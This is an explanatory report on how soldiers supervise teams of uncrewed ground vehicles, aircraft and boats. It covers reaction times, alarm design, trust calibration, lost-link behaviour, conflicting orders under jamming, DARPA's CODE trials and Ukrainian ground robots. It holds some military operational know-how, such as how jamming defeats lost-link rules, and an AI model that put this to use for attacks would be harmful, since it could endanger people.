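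In the river crossing, the sergeant directs twelve vehicles, so the simple ratio is twelve to one. Her six aircraft fly for 20 minutes on a battery, so keeping them all in the air takes about 18 battery changes an hour. At three minutes each, that is a full-time job for one soldier. Suppose two more load the vehicles and tie them down on the boats, one does repairs, one studies the pictures and one keeps people clear of the launch point. If nine of the twelve vehicles are working at any given time, the ratio during the mission is only nine vehicles to seven people, including the sergeant, or about 1.3.

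Counting preparation and packing up lowers the ratio of vehicle hours to human hours further. If the same seven people spend two hours getting ready, four hours on the crossing and one hour packing up, they work 49 hours in total. The vehicles do 36 hours of useful work, or about 0.7 hours for each hour of human work.

Some of the safety staff are there because it is a trial, and an army might do without them in war, though it would then probably need soldiers to guard the launch point. It makes sense to publish the ratio of vehicles to people both with and without the safety staff, along with the number of interventions per hour.

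A team with a ratio below one can still be useful. Its value depends on how many people would otherwise do the job and where they would be. If four crewed trucks needed eight soldiers to drive them across the river, the uncrewed column would save only one soldier, but it would keep the other seven on the near bank.

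## What a supervisor can notice, understand and correct in time

Each vehicle in the sergeant's team has a stop button on her screen, but she may be too slow to prevent damage even when no other vehicle is waiting for her. She must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and transmit the command early enough for the vehicle to obey before the damage happens.

### Eight seconds to a ditch

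Suppose a ground vehicle is driving at 5 metres per second towards a ditch 40 metres ahead that its sensors have missed. It will reach the ditch in 8 seconds, but braking at 3 metres per second squared takes about 4 metres, so it must start braking within about 7 seconds. The sergeant needs 4 seconds to notice something odd on the video and another 5 to recognise a ditch and decide to stop. Her command takes 2 more seconds to reach the vehicle and take effect. The total is 11 seconds, about 4 seconds too long.

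| Change | Ditch is ahead by | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 59 m | In the ditch |
| Drive at 3 metres per second | 40 m | 35 m | Stops in time |
| Alarm cuts noticing to 1 second | 40 m | 44 m | In the ditch |
| Same alarm, 10 metres earlier | 50 m | 44 m | Stops in time |
| Automatic stop after half a second | 40 m | 7 m | Stops in time |
| Another camera feed | 40 m | 59 m or more | In the ditch |

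An alarm at 40 metres fails because the vehicle covers that distance in the 8 seconds she still needs. The alarm has to come earlier, which is possible if one of the aircraft has already mapped the ditch. An automatic stop works best, but a vehicle can't brake for a ditch it hasn't detected. It can still halt at the edge of ground that its sensors haven't measured and prompt her to look. Her 11 seconds then delay the column, but it doesn't lose a vehicle.

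Another camera feed helps a supervisor only if it shows her a hazard, such as a ditch, sooner, and it gives her more to watch. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, gave ten experienced military operators three simulated aircraft, each with its own video. The operators had to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven of the ten quit before the four-minute scenarios ended. In a later test with four feeds, some operators working alone neglected one feed.

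Research on self-driving cars addresses part of the same problem. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request for help and the driver's first conscious input. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulated car asked for help 7 seconds before a collision, close to the 8 seconds in the example. But its driver had a warning, no radio delay and only one vehicle to think about, while the sergeant loses 4 seconds before she notices that anything is wrong.

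### Noticing, understanding and foreseeing

The researcher Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as noticing what matters, understanding it and foreseeing what follows. An operator can fail at any of these three levels. She may not see that an aircraft's battery is at 30 percent. She may see it but not realise that the flight home is into the wind. Or she may realise that and still not foresee that the aircraft will come down in a village.

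Porat and colleagues also had five experienced operators monitor the condition of several simulated aircraft. The operators took an average of three minutes to notice that an aircraft had left its route, but only five seconds when the display included an alert. A ground vehicle moving at 5 metres per second would travel 900 metres in three minutes and 25 metres in five seconds.

The alert didn't show what had caused a fault, though, so operators still took 13 minutes on average to find out. The researchers then added a graph showing how each reading had changed over time, which cut the search to less than five minutes in 95 percent of cases. The same five people tried every version, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Operators who stopped to investigate faults with the graph could supervise only about ten aircraft instead of 15 or more.

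Xu and colleagues measured their six pilots' situation awareness by freezing the simulation, hiding the display and asking questions, such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many would probably stop within the next minute. The pilots' average score on questions about the state of the drones was 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Their score on questions about the progress of the mission fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.70.

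With fifteen drones, pilots tended to leave the fleet alone except to deal with alerts. One said he no longer had the resources to improve the plan and just tried to keep every drone safe. Pilots with larger fleets also had more satellite-positioning faults to track, so the number of drones may not be the only cause of the drop.

The other common method is to ask people to rate their own awareness. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, used it with 18 people at Cranfield University in England. Each participant watched one simulated vehicle at a time, on the ground or in the air. After about ten seconds a tone sounded, and up to three other vehicles closed in from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. The participant then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what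 order. Participants relied on screens, a vest that vibrated in a different place for each direction, or both.

| Average awareness score | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Aircraft | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Hazards in the air were harder to follow because they could come from 14 positions at three heights instead of eight on one level. The vest raised the scores with no significant increase in reported workload, even with the screens off. This is promising for an operator whose eyes are busy, although 18 people may be too few to detect a small increase.

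The scores are an imperfect measure of awareness. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work finding that such ratings follow people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. The formula also subtracts how demanding the situation felt, so a harder task lowers the score even if people notice just as much. Participants had unlimited time to answer, whereas a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second covers 50 metres in little more than 3 seconds. The study therefore shows how aware people felt, but not whether they could have intervened in time.

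### Watching a machine that is usually right

The main problem for a supervisor is that automation often makes people worse at catching what the machine misses. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) lists two earlier works by psychologists among those showing this. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks engineers couldn't automate, while taking away the practice they need to do them. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse".

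A supervisor's attention fades first. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines vigilance decrement as a falling chance of spotting rare but relevant events the longer a person watches. Railways have long made drivers hold down a pedal or press a button at intervals to prove they are awake, but drivers learned to do this automatically, even when they had lost track of what was happening. A similar button on the sergeant's console would show that she was awake, but not that she was following the boats.

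Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 people monitor a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge its actions, which came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After longer waits, the participants reacted more slowly and looked around the display less.

Giving an operator fewer vehicles can therefore make her less alert. With one vehicle that needs help every ten minutes, she waits much longer than 92 seconds between requests, whereas with twelve such vehicles, one needs help every 50 seconds on average. Porat and colleagues reported that a mission in which two operators shared two aircraft was calm to the point of boredom.

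People who have stopped expecting errors may also stop looking for them. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in 2018 as an example of the danger of inattentive drivers. Technology that monitors drivers may not be enough to keep them attentive. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people in Munich drive a simulated commute five times each. Cameras tracked their eyes, and the car warned them if they looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a stretch. When the car failed without warning, the researchers still found the drivers' behaviour "alarming". An operator who looked away for 5 seconds would have only 3 seconds left before the vehicle reached the ditch.

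Manual skill fades too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study finding that flight-deck automation erodes airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills. If the sergeant lets software land the boats all year, she will be out of practice when it fails and she has to land one by hand. The software may well fail because the current is unusually strong.

### Alarms that are usually wrong

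Operators can learn to ignore an alarm when most of its warnings are false, even if the detector is accurate. Suppose the vehicles cross 1,000 patches of ground in a night, and five of them contain a ditch. A detector catches all five but also flags 5 percent of the safe patches, which is about 50 false alarms. It classifies about 95 percent of the patches correctly, yet only one alarm in eleven is real, so a sergeant who ignores an alarm will usually be right.

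Lowering the sensitivity would reduce the false alarms, but the detector might miss a ditch. It is probably better to let weak warnings slow the vehicle and to alert the supervisor only to strong ones.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that an aid less than about 70 to 75 percent reliable can be worse than no aid. People also tend to underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect. The sergeant may therefore switch off a detector that is still useful.

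### Why a group is harder to read

When a truck turns left, the operator can usually see where it is going, but a left turn by one aircraft in a swarm is harder to interpret. The aircraft may be avoiding a neighbour, starting a new task or drifting because of a faulty compass, and the swarm as a whole may not change course.

People can follow only about three to five moving objects individually, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, a summary of US Army research. They see a larger set as one group and quickly judge its average position or direction. In the Army's experiment, 24 people watched a group of triangles cross a screen in a line, an arc or a wave until the group went out of sight. They then clicked where and when they expected it to be.

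*Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* (Alzihabi, Elkin-Frankston and colleagues, 2023) found that people underestimated time and were less accurate about position when the movement was complex. An operator who made the same mistakes would look for a hidden swarm in the wrong place at the wrong time. Whether the triangles representing the swarm moved in lockstep or followed a leader made little difference. An earlier experiment, *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* (2019), found better predictions when the group moved as one unit, so designers can't yet count on either arrangement to make a swarm easier to predict.

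A simpler display may help. *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* compared a full view of a swarm with a display of only its average position and an ellipse drawn around it. People predicted the swarm's movement equally well with both, but did worse when they saw only the leaders.

The summary shows an operator where the swarm is going, but it can hide a single vehicle in trouble. If one of ten aircraft strays 200 metres towards the village, the average position moves by 20 metres. In a swarm of 100, it moves by 2 metres. The display should show the summary and mark any vehicle that departs from its task or exceeds its limits.

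Designers can also make a machine's movement legible, so that a watcher can tell its goal from the way it moves. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people correctly identified the goal of a single simulated robot in 54 of 100 trials when it moved ordinarily and in 96 of 100 when it moved to reveal its goal. In a swarm, however, more revealing paths might use extra battery and get in the way of other vehicles, and they would show the enemy where the swarm was going. Drawing each group's intended path on the operator's screen avoids these problems.

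### How far soldiers trusted their robots

An operator's trust is calibrated if she relies on a machine as much as its performance at the task warrants. If a vehicle rarely fails on gravel but often gets stuck in mud, she can look away on gravel but should watch it in mud. Nkusi and colleagues define overtrust as expecting more of a system than it can do. If she expects less than it can do, she wastes effort driving by hand where the software would have managed.

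A platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested armed robotic combat vehicles with live fire in 2020. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, measured trust mainly with questionnaires. The soldiers who drove the robotic vehicles rated their trust in the cameras and other awareness systems at an average of 26 out of 100, and the gunners rated theirs at 51. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.6 and gunners at 3.5. None of the average ratings of the vehicles reached the neutral score of 4.

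The soldiers' behavior mostly matched what they said. They chose to do many tasks by hand, even after substantial training, and were slow to adopt the new technology. Three of the four crews still scored at least 600 out of 700 in gunnery, while the least experienced crew scored 299. Because the soldiers did so much by hand, the high scores are better evidence of their skill than of the vehicles' autonomy.

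But driving manually doesn't prove distrust, because the vehicles had a speed limit in autonomous mode and even a soldier who trusted the software might have taken over to go faster. The questionnaires have a similar weakness, because gunners rated the self-driving function poorly without having used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have influenced their ratings.

The low ratings may also have been justified, since these were early prototypes with technical faults. The study doesn't report how often they failed, so readers can't tell whether the soldiers trusted them too little.

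To supplement questionnaires, Army researchers recorded the crew on video and audio in a simulation with West Point cadets and measured heart rate and skin conductance with a wrist monitor, according to the U.S. Army. At Fort Carson they analysed what crews said during four gunnery runs. Words such as "look" and "saw" made up 6 to 8 percent of the talk in most runs, but only about 4 percent in the lowest-scoring one. Four runs are too few to establish a pattern, and talk about looking for targets doesn't directly measure trust in a vehicle.

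A more direct test would be to give an operator 100 plans, ten of which contain a planted error. An operator who approves all 100 trusts the software too much, and one who rejects 50 trusts it too little, even if those 50 include all ten with errors.

### Does more autonomy make people worse at taking over?

*Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of warnings in self-driving cars, describes what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: adding automation and making it more reliable lowers the chance that the people overseeing it will know what matters and be able to take over. The operator has less to do, but she also watches less, gets less practice and receives only the problems that the software couldn't solve. *Buzz Buzz* describes a 2009 experiment in which drivers using automation responded to critical events much later than people driving by hand, even with an audible request to take over.

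*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that in some contexts, being comfortable with the automation led to drifting attention or weaker manual skill, but in others, similar trust helped people stay calm and take over smoothly.

Less autonomy is not necessarily safer, even where the effect is real. Suppose a team makes ten dangerous errors a night and an alert operator catches nine, so one gets through. If better software cuts the errors to two and she catches only one, one still gets through, but she has had far less to do. If she catches neither, two get through. An army needs to know how many dangerous errors the team makes and how many the operator catches, and it can't get either number from a low workload score.

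One response to this problem is adaptive autonomy, in which the software takes on more or less of the work as conditions change. It might let the sergeant handle a boat landing when things are quiet and take over all the steering in an ambush. In their review of earlier work, Porat and colleagues describe promising results from letting pilots switch between manual control and prepared plays during a mission. They also cite an experiment in which people performed better when two closely linked tasks had the same level of automation, because they were less likely to lose track of what the software was doing. A system that keeps changing its level of automation could make it harder to keep track again.

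Recent changes in the number of vehicles can also affect an operator's workload and accuracy. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones and asked for the colour of one that vanished. People tended to report a higher workload after a small reduction in the number of drones than when the number had stayed at the lower level. Taking two vehicles away from an overloaded operator may therefore not relieve her at once. Accuracy fell when the number rose by eight in one step. The effects of small changes were modest, and spotting a missing dot is much simpler than running a mission.

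Better displays are the remedy with the most direct evidence. In the tests with experienced operators, alerts and graphs helped them notice and understand problems much faster. But displays cannot restore the skill of landing a boat by hand, and drawing attention to one vehicle can take it away from the rest. An early version of Xu and colleagues' display automatically centred on the selected drone, zoomed in and followed it. Pilots got to that drone faster but said they lost sight of the wider mission, so the developers made the zoom gentler. Two pilots also wanted to group drones by building so they could supervise a few groups instead of fifteen separate machines.

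Practice with failures might restore some of it. In the second Munich study, the car sometimes reached its limits and asked the driver to take over with 4 seconds' notice. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing these limits calibrated drivers' trust, kept them watching and improved how they intervened. The study without such limits used different drivers, which could explain some of the difference.

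The benefit may not last long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an October study of people checking the work of software agents, found that participants caught hidden errors more often just after a visible failure, but that the advantage shrank once a correct result came in between. If operators of vehicles behave the same way, one bad day in training won't keep the sergeant alert through a night of good crossings. She would need planted failures and manual landings at irregular intervals throughout the year. Most of these would have to happen in exercises, because a planted failure on a real supply run could distract her from a real one.

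## Control over weak or broken links on land, in the air and at sea

However much a sergeant practises landing autonomous boats, she cannot direct one that isn't receiving her commands. A vehicle that needs its radio link for every move stops being useful when the link fails. A vehicle that can operate without the link can continue, but soldiers cannot recall it until the link returns.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the link a "tether" and says that most drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats fall out of the sky or drift off course if they lose it. Building vehicles that don't need the link is also risky. Suppose the enemy jams the sergeant's link, drowning out its signal with radio noise, just as an enemy patrol reaches the far landing. If her vehicles need the link, the company gets no ammunition, but if they can run without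 it, they will carry on to the landing and the patrol will take the ammunition.

### What a vehicle does when it hears nothing

Lost-link behaviour is what a vehicle does, following instructions already stored on board, when it can no longer receive its operator's signals. Five such behaviours are common, and each poses a different danger at the river.

| Behaviour | Meaning | Danger at the river |
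|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halt on the spot | A ground vehicle blocks the only ramp; a boat with its engine off drifts towards the village |
| Return | Go back to an agreed point | A loaded boat turns round into the path of the next one; aircraft lead the enemy to the launch point |
| Hold | Wait nearby, by circling or by running the engine against the current | An aircraft circles until it can't reach home |
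| Continue | Carry on with the last order | The column delivers its loads to a landing the enemy has taken |
| Continue with narrower permission | Finish the current step, then wait | Loads pile up on the far bank, waiting for an approval that can't arrive |

The best response to a lost link can change during a single trip. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, describes a robot that fetched a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk in March 2026. It drove about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours, survived a drone hit and briefly lost its link. An empty robot on the way out can stop with little harm, but stopping with a casualty aboard could kill him, so the robot would do better to keep driving home along ground it has already crossed. Someone therefore has to change the lost-link behaviour when the casualty is loaded, or the software has to do it automatically.

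The vehicle also needs a rule for how long it must go without a signal before it treats the link as lost. Suppose a ground vehicle passes behind a barn at 5 metres per second and loses its signal for 30 metres, or six seconds. If it stops after two seconds without a signal, it will be behind the barn, where it cannot receive the order to continue. A ten-second limit gets it past the barn, but also lets it drive 50 metres when the link really is lost. It could instead reverse to the last place where it had a signal. This works when a barn or hill blocks the signal but may not work against jamming, so the vehicle needs a further instruction in case there is no signal there either.

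Links can also fail in one direction. If a boat receives the sergeant's orders but she receives nothing back, it carries them out while her screen stays frozen. She orders it 20 metres downstream, sees nothing happen and repeats the order, and the boat moves 40 metres. An order that specifies a destination is safer, because the boat ends up where she wants it even if it receives the order twice.

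If the relay aircraft loses contact with the sergeant, it should hold its position for as long as its battery allows. If it flies home, every vehicle that depends on it also loses contact, and one fault can send half the team home.

### What still gets through a weak link

Teleoperation usually fails first on a weak link, because video needs far more capacity than orders do. If twelve vehicles each send a 100-byte report every second with their position, battery level and task, together they use 9,600 bits per second. One usable video feed might use 4 million.

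Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that Ukrainian terminals for Starlink, a satellite internet service, often provide as little as 10 million bits per second. It says the resulting poor video makes the robots less effective. At the rates above, that is enough for two video feeds or for reports from 12,500 vehicles. Reports need far less capacity than video, which is a good reason to give vehicles tasks instead of steering them, even if each vehicle has its own operator.

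Distance sets the minimum delay. The travel times below are calculated from the speed of light or sound. The data rates are illustrative round figures, and real rates vary widely with range and equipment.

| Link | One-way travel time | Data rate (bits per second) | Time to send a one-megabyte picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio over 10 km | 0.00003 seconds | 10 million | 0.8 seconds |
| Satellite 550 km up | 0.004 seconds | 10 million | 0.8 seconds |
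| Satellite 36,000 km up | 0.24 seconds | 1 million | 8 seconds |
| Sound through 10 km of water | 6.7 seconds | 1,000 | 2.2 hours |

Air&Cosmos' *Connectivité sur le front*, a French report, describes growing complaints about the Ukrainian forces' dependence on Starlink, and excessive delay is one of the main ones. Starlink's satellites orbit low enough that signal travel time alone should not prevent remote driving, so the extra delay presumably comes from ground stations, busy networks and video processing. If the picture and the driver's correction together take half a second, a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second travels 2.5 metres before it responds, about the width of a truck.

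### Ground vehicles and aircraft

Ground vehicles have low antennas, so hills, buildings and trees easily block their signals. Jorge Rivero, who wrote *Networked for War*, operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. His team's missions failed most often because the robot went behind a building or into a ditch and lost its link. The team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

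Forests caused similar trouble for a much larger fleet at Crystal Arrow, a Latvian-led exercise in May 2026 with hundreds of ground vehicles. According to Developments Today's *Autonomy still depends on connectivity*, operators reported that dense woodland repeatedly interfered with control and data.

A ground vehicle that loses its link can usually stop without damaging itself. Stopping is less helpful in the US Army's Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability, which is meant to clear minefields and other obstacles under enemy fire, because a vehicle that stops in the lane it is clearing blocks everyone behind it. Military Times reports that the Army chose four companies in July 2026 to build prototypes with autonomous control from beyond line of sight, and plans to assess the unit in early 2027.

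Aircraft get better reception because they are higher. Over flat ground, the distance to the horizon in kilometres is roughly 3.6 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres. The horizon is about 5 kilometres away for an antenna at 2 metres and about 28 kilometres away for an aircraft at 60 metres. Height makes aircraft good relays, but it also exposes them to jamming that a hill would block from reaching a truck. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, says land drones are harder to jam than aerial ones.

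An aircraft can wait for its link to come back only as long as its battery allows. One of the sergeant's aircraft has 20 minutes of battery and needs five to get home. If it loses contact after 11 minutes, it can wait until minute 14 and still land with a minute to spare, if there is no headwind. A jammer could cut off all six aircraft at once and cause them all to fly home together, so each needs its own return height.

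An aircraft that returns home when it loses its link also needs a way to navigate there, and an enemy who jams the link may jam satellite positioning too. Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, writes that the Ukrainian 3rd Corps set up radio beacons on the ground to keep its drones flying through heavy jamming of satellite positioning during Operation Vivaldi, an offensive around Lyman that Ukraine revealed in September 2026. The corps also used large bomber drones to carry ground robots to the flanks and rear of Russian positions. Returning home is a poor response to a lost link for those robots, because they would have to drive through the enemy.

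### Boats and submarines

In a current of half a metre per second, a boat with its engine off drifts about 43 kilometres in a day. Running the engine to hold position uses fuel. A boat on open water usually has a clear view of the sky, so it can often use a satellite link. Radio between boats is more limited, because two boats with antennas 4 metres above the water lose line of sight at about 14 kilometres, or sooner in high waves.

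Some autonomous boats stay at sea for weeks, and their orders go out of date. A forbidden area drawn around a fishing fleet, for example, is useless after the fleet moves. Long missions therefore need regular updates to the boat's limits, and a rule for what the boat may still do if it misses an update.

Some missions need links to more than one kind of vehicle. In July 2026, according to Bidochko, a Ukrainian uncrewed boat landed a ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot engaged targets with a remotely operated machine gun that had software to help with aiming. The soldiers who carried out the mission believe it was the first of its kind. If the robot's signal goes through the boat in such a landing, the boat's lost-link behaviour also affects the robot, because a boat that returns home after losing its link will leave the armed robot stranded on the beach.

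Submarines have the worst links. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within metres. Very low frequencies reach deeper, but they carry only short messages from large transmitters on shore, and the submarine can't reply the same way. Sound travels much further, but at about 1,500 metres per second, so a question and answer over 10 kilometres takes more than 13 seconds. Anyone listening may hear both.

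An uncrewed submarine therefore has to treat loss of contact as normal. One that comes up every four hours to raise an antenna could have its task cancelled just after it dives. At 2 metres per second, it would travel another 29 kilometres before it received the order. It also can't receive satellite positioning signals under water, so with an error of one centimetre per metre travelled, its estimated position would be off by 290 metres by then.

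These differences affect how much autonomy each vehicle needs. An operator can drive a truck remotely over a good link and can often leave it parked if the link fails. An uncrewed submarine has to steer itself as soon as it dives, even if its commander would prefer to approve each move.

### Limits that travel with the vehicle

Limits stored on board a vehicle still apply when its link fails. The sergeant can restrict where her vehicles go, when they start, which tasks they do and how fast they move. She can also withhold permission for particular actions, such as landing anywhere except the two places she has named. The lock on her armed ground vehicle's gun is already one such limit. Some fielded vehicles accept detailed limits. *93% of route without operator*, a report by the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, describes a supply robot whose operator can set a different speed for each section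 of its route.

A vehicle applies the 300-metre limit around the village using an estimate of its own position. If a ground vehicle loses satellite positioning and its error reaches 20 metres after two kilometres, it should keep an estimated distance of 320 metres. The program could widen the forbidden area automatically as the error grows, but this could close off the only route.

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe one way to separate enforcing limits from planning. Learned software proposes actions, and a rules program checks each consequential one before it happens. They argue that control requires a check that can block an action, because telling a model to be careful is not enough. This is sensible, but their company built the system, and the teams of 200 aircraft it coordinated were simulated.

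When the rules program rejects a plan, the vehicle must also have something safe to do instead. A truck can stand still, but an aircraft can't. Grosvenor and colleagues draw on an older arrangement called Simplex, which hands control to a simpler, verified program when the main one approaches a limit. For an aircraft, the simpler program might just climb to a clear height and fly home.

Permission can also expire. If a boat's permission to launch lasts five minutes unless the sergeant renews it, the boat can't start an unwanted crossing more than five minutes after she loses contact. But permission shouldn't expire in midstream, where the boat can't safely stop. It makes more sense to check for a live link just before the boat casts off, and then let it finish the crossing.

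This gives a jammer some power over the column. If the link is down at random a fifth of the time, the chance that all four crossings start on time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. Without the check, all four start on time even if the captain has cancelled them. She has to decide before the mission whether she would rather risk late crossings or cancelled ones going ahead, since she may not be able to change her mind later.

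### One team with two orders

A team that splits into groups can stay coordinated without contact between them if its plan covers loss of contact. Each task needs an assigned vehicle, a time and a fallback. A group can redistribute tasks among the vehicles it is still in contact with, but it should leave a silent vehicle's task alone until an agreed time, because that vehicle may still be doing it. How long to wait depends on what happens if two vehicles do the same task. Two aircraft watching the same bank at different heights waste some battery, whereas two boats arriving at the same landing may collide. The plan should also set a place and time for the groups to get back in touch.

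Changing an order while the team is split is harder. Suppose order 7 sends the column across the river. At ten past three, the captain learns that an enemy patrol is near the far landing and issues order 8, which brings everything back. Seven vehicles receive it: two ground vehicles, one boat and four aircraft. The other five don't receive it because they are behind a bend in the river. One ground vehicle is already on the far bank, another is in midstream on the second boat, and two aircraft are watching over them.

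All twelve vehicles now obey the latest order they hold, but their actions conflict. The second boat delivers its load near the patrol, then returns for a load that is no longer there. If the relay aircraft is one of the four vehicles that received order 8, it flies home, and the other group loses its best chance of receiving the cancellation. A cancellation should therefore also specify which vehicle leaves last. The relay should first fly towards the group that is out of contact, repeat the new order and leave only when its battery level requires it.

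When the groups regain contact, their software must choose between the two orders. A vote would be a poor method because the result would depend on how many vehicles the bend had hidden. Here the cancellation would win by seven to five, but with two more vehicles hidden, the old order would have won by the same margin. Timestamps are better, but the vehicles' clocks may have drifted apart. Serial numbers are more reliable, since order 8 replaces order 7, as long as only one person can issue them. If an officer on the far bank issued his own order 8, software couldn't settle the conflict, because the answer depends on who has authority.

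The captain can't remove the uncertainty by asking for a receipt. If the receipt gets lost, she doesn't know that the group has her order, and even if it arrives, the group doesn't know that she received it. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, after two generals who must attack together but whose messengers may be captured. When messages can be lost, no exchange of them can guarantee that both sides will act together.

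Suppose some exchange of messages guarantees that two parties will act together, even though any message may be lost. In the shortest such exchange, the sender of the last message gets no reply, so she can't know whether it arrived and must act the same way in either case. The receiver must then also act the same way in either case, or the guarantee would fail. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

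Repetition can still make a misunderstanding unlikely. If each message has an even chance of arriving, the chance that ten in a row fail is about one in a thousand. But repetition doesn't help while a hill blocks every message. It is safer to write orders that do little harm when only half the team receives them. If each boat needs a new go-ahead before each crossing, the second boat will finish its current crossing but won't start another, even though it never receives the cancellation.

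### DARPA's CODE trials

DARPA tested a team under such conditions in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes the aim as software that could be added to existing aircraft and would keep working despite limited bandwidth and broken communications.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports a three-week series of ground and flight tests in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human mission commander gave the aircraft objectives and supervised them at first. The testers then cut off their communications and satellite positioning for extended periods. The aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan, divided the work among themselves, and searched for and engaged targets behind simulated air defences, including some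 that appeared unexpectedly.

In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones flew four runs, again with communications offline and satellite positioning unavailable for part of the time (DARPA, 2019). Until then, an aircraft that lost its link would revert to its last programmed mission. With CODE, the aircraft shared information and adapted their plan to new threats and targets. DARPA said that this allowed one operator to command several aircraft, whereas existing procedures required at least one operator for each.

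The trials are good evidence that a small team can continue a mission and adjust its plan without live direction. Because the real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those DARPA had in mind, and the threats were virtual and scaled down to match, the trials are weaker evidence about combat. DARPA's announcements give no rate of success or failure.

They also don't describe a cancellation that reached only some or none of the aircraft. The programme aimed to have the aircraft continue towards an objective, so its success provides little information about how to stop a team that has lost contact. DARPA handed the software to the US Navy's aviation command, which planned to make it available to the other services.

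### How Ukrainian operators keep control

Ukraine provides much more experience, mostly with the remotely controlled or partly autonomous ground vehicles that Rowland and Hester described. Bidochko counts more than 100,000 frontline missions for these vehicles by 20 August 2026, and UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reports 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October alone.

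Some of the most famous missions were less autonomous than they sound. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes two Russian soldiers surrendering to ground robots and drones with no Ukrainian soldier in sight. A pilot controlled the machines from miles behind the front. Kirichenko describes a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a position for 45 days, but needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours.

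*Networked for War* reports that operators connect to their vehicles by satellite terminal, line-of-sight radio, fibre-optic cable or relay aircraft, depending on distance, terrain and jamming. They still struggle to keep a reliable connection, partly because their own side's jammers interfere with their radios. Brigade workshops change frequencies and software as Russian jamming changes.

Ukraine's army is also converting Humvees, which are American military trucks, to remote control through Starlink satellites, according to Amir (2026), in *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink*. Suppose such a truck also had a backup radio and stopped automatically if both links failed. If Starlink were down 10 percent of the time and radio 20 percent, and the failures were unrelated, both would be down only 2 percent of the time. But they may well be related,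 since dense trees can block both links and one explosion can destroy both antennas. Stopping would also make the Humvee an easy target for a drone.

A fibre-optic cable avoids radio jamming, but B1 TV's *Ucraina testează un „transportator de drone” terestru*, a Romanian report, notes that the cable's length limits a drone's range and that the cable can snag or break. The report describes a ground robot that carries up to four fibre-optic drones towards the front and acts as their base station. The cable protects the connection between robot and drone from jamming, but the operator still needs another link to the robot.

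Connectivity is the biggest single constraint on ground robots, according to an April 2026 interview with Vladyslav Urubkov of Come Back Alive, a foundation that helps equip the Ukrainian armed forces. The interview, part of the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series*, also warns against relying on one satellite provider. A unit with several kinds of link can survive the loss of one, but a unit whose terminals all come from the same company may lose them all at once.

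According to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center, Ukraine is aiming for a standard in which software handles most processes but a person always makes the final decision to move, fire or detonate. If that rule were applied literally to movement, a robot would have to stop whenever its link failed. If a person approved the whole route beforehand instead, the robot could keep moving, but the person would have less control over each part of the trip.

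CSIS says that software aids for target recognition and navigation are routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a vehicle that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. In one such aid, terminal guidance, an operator picks a destination or target and software steers the last stretch. This is useful because a drone often loses radio line of sight as it descends near its target.

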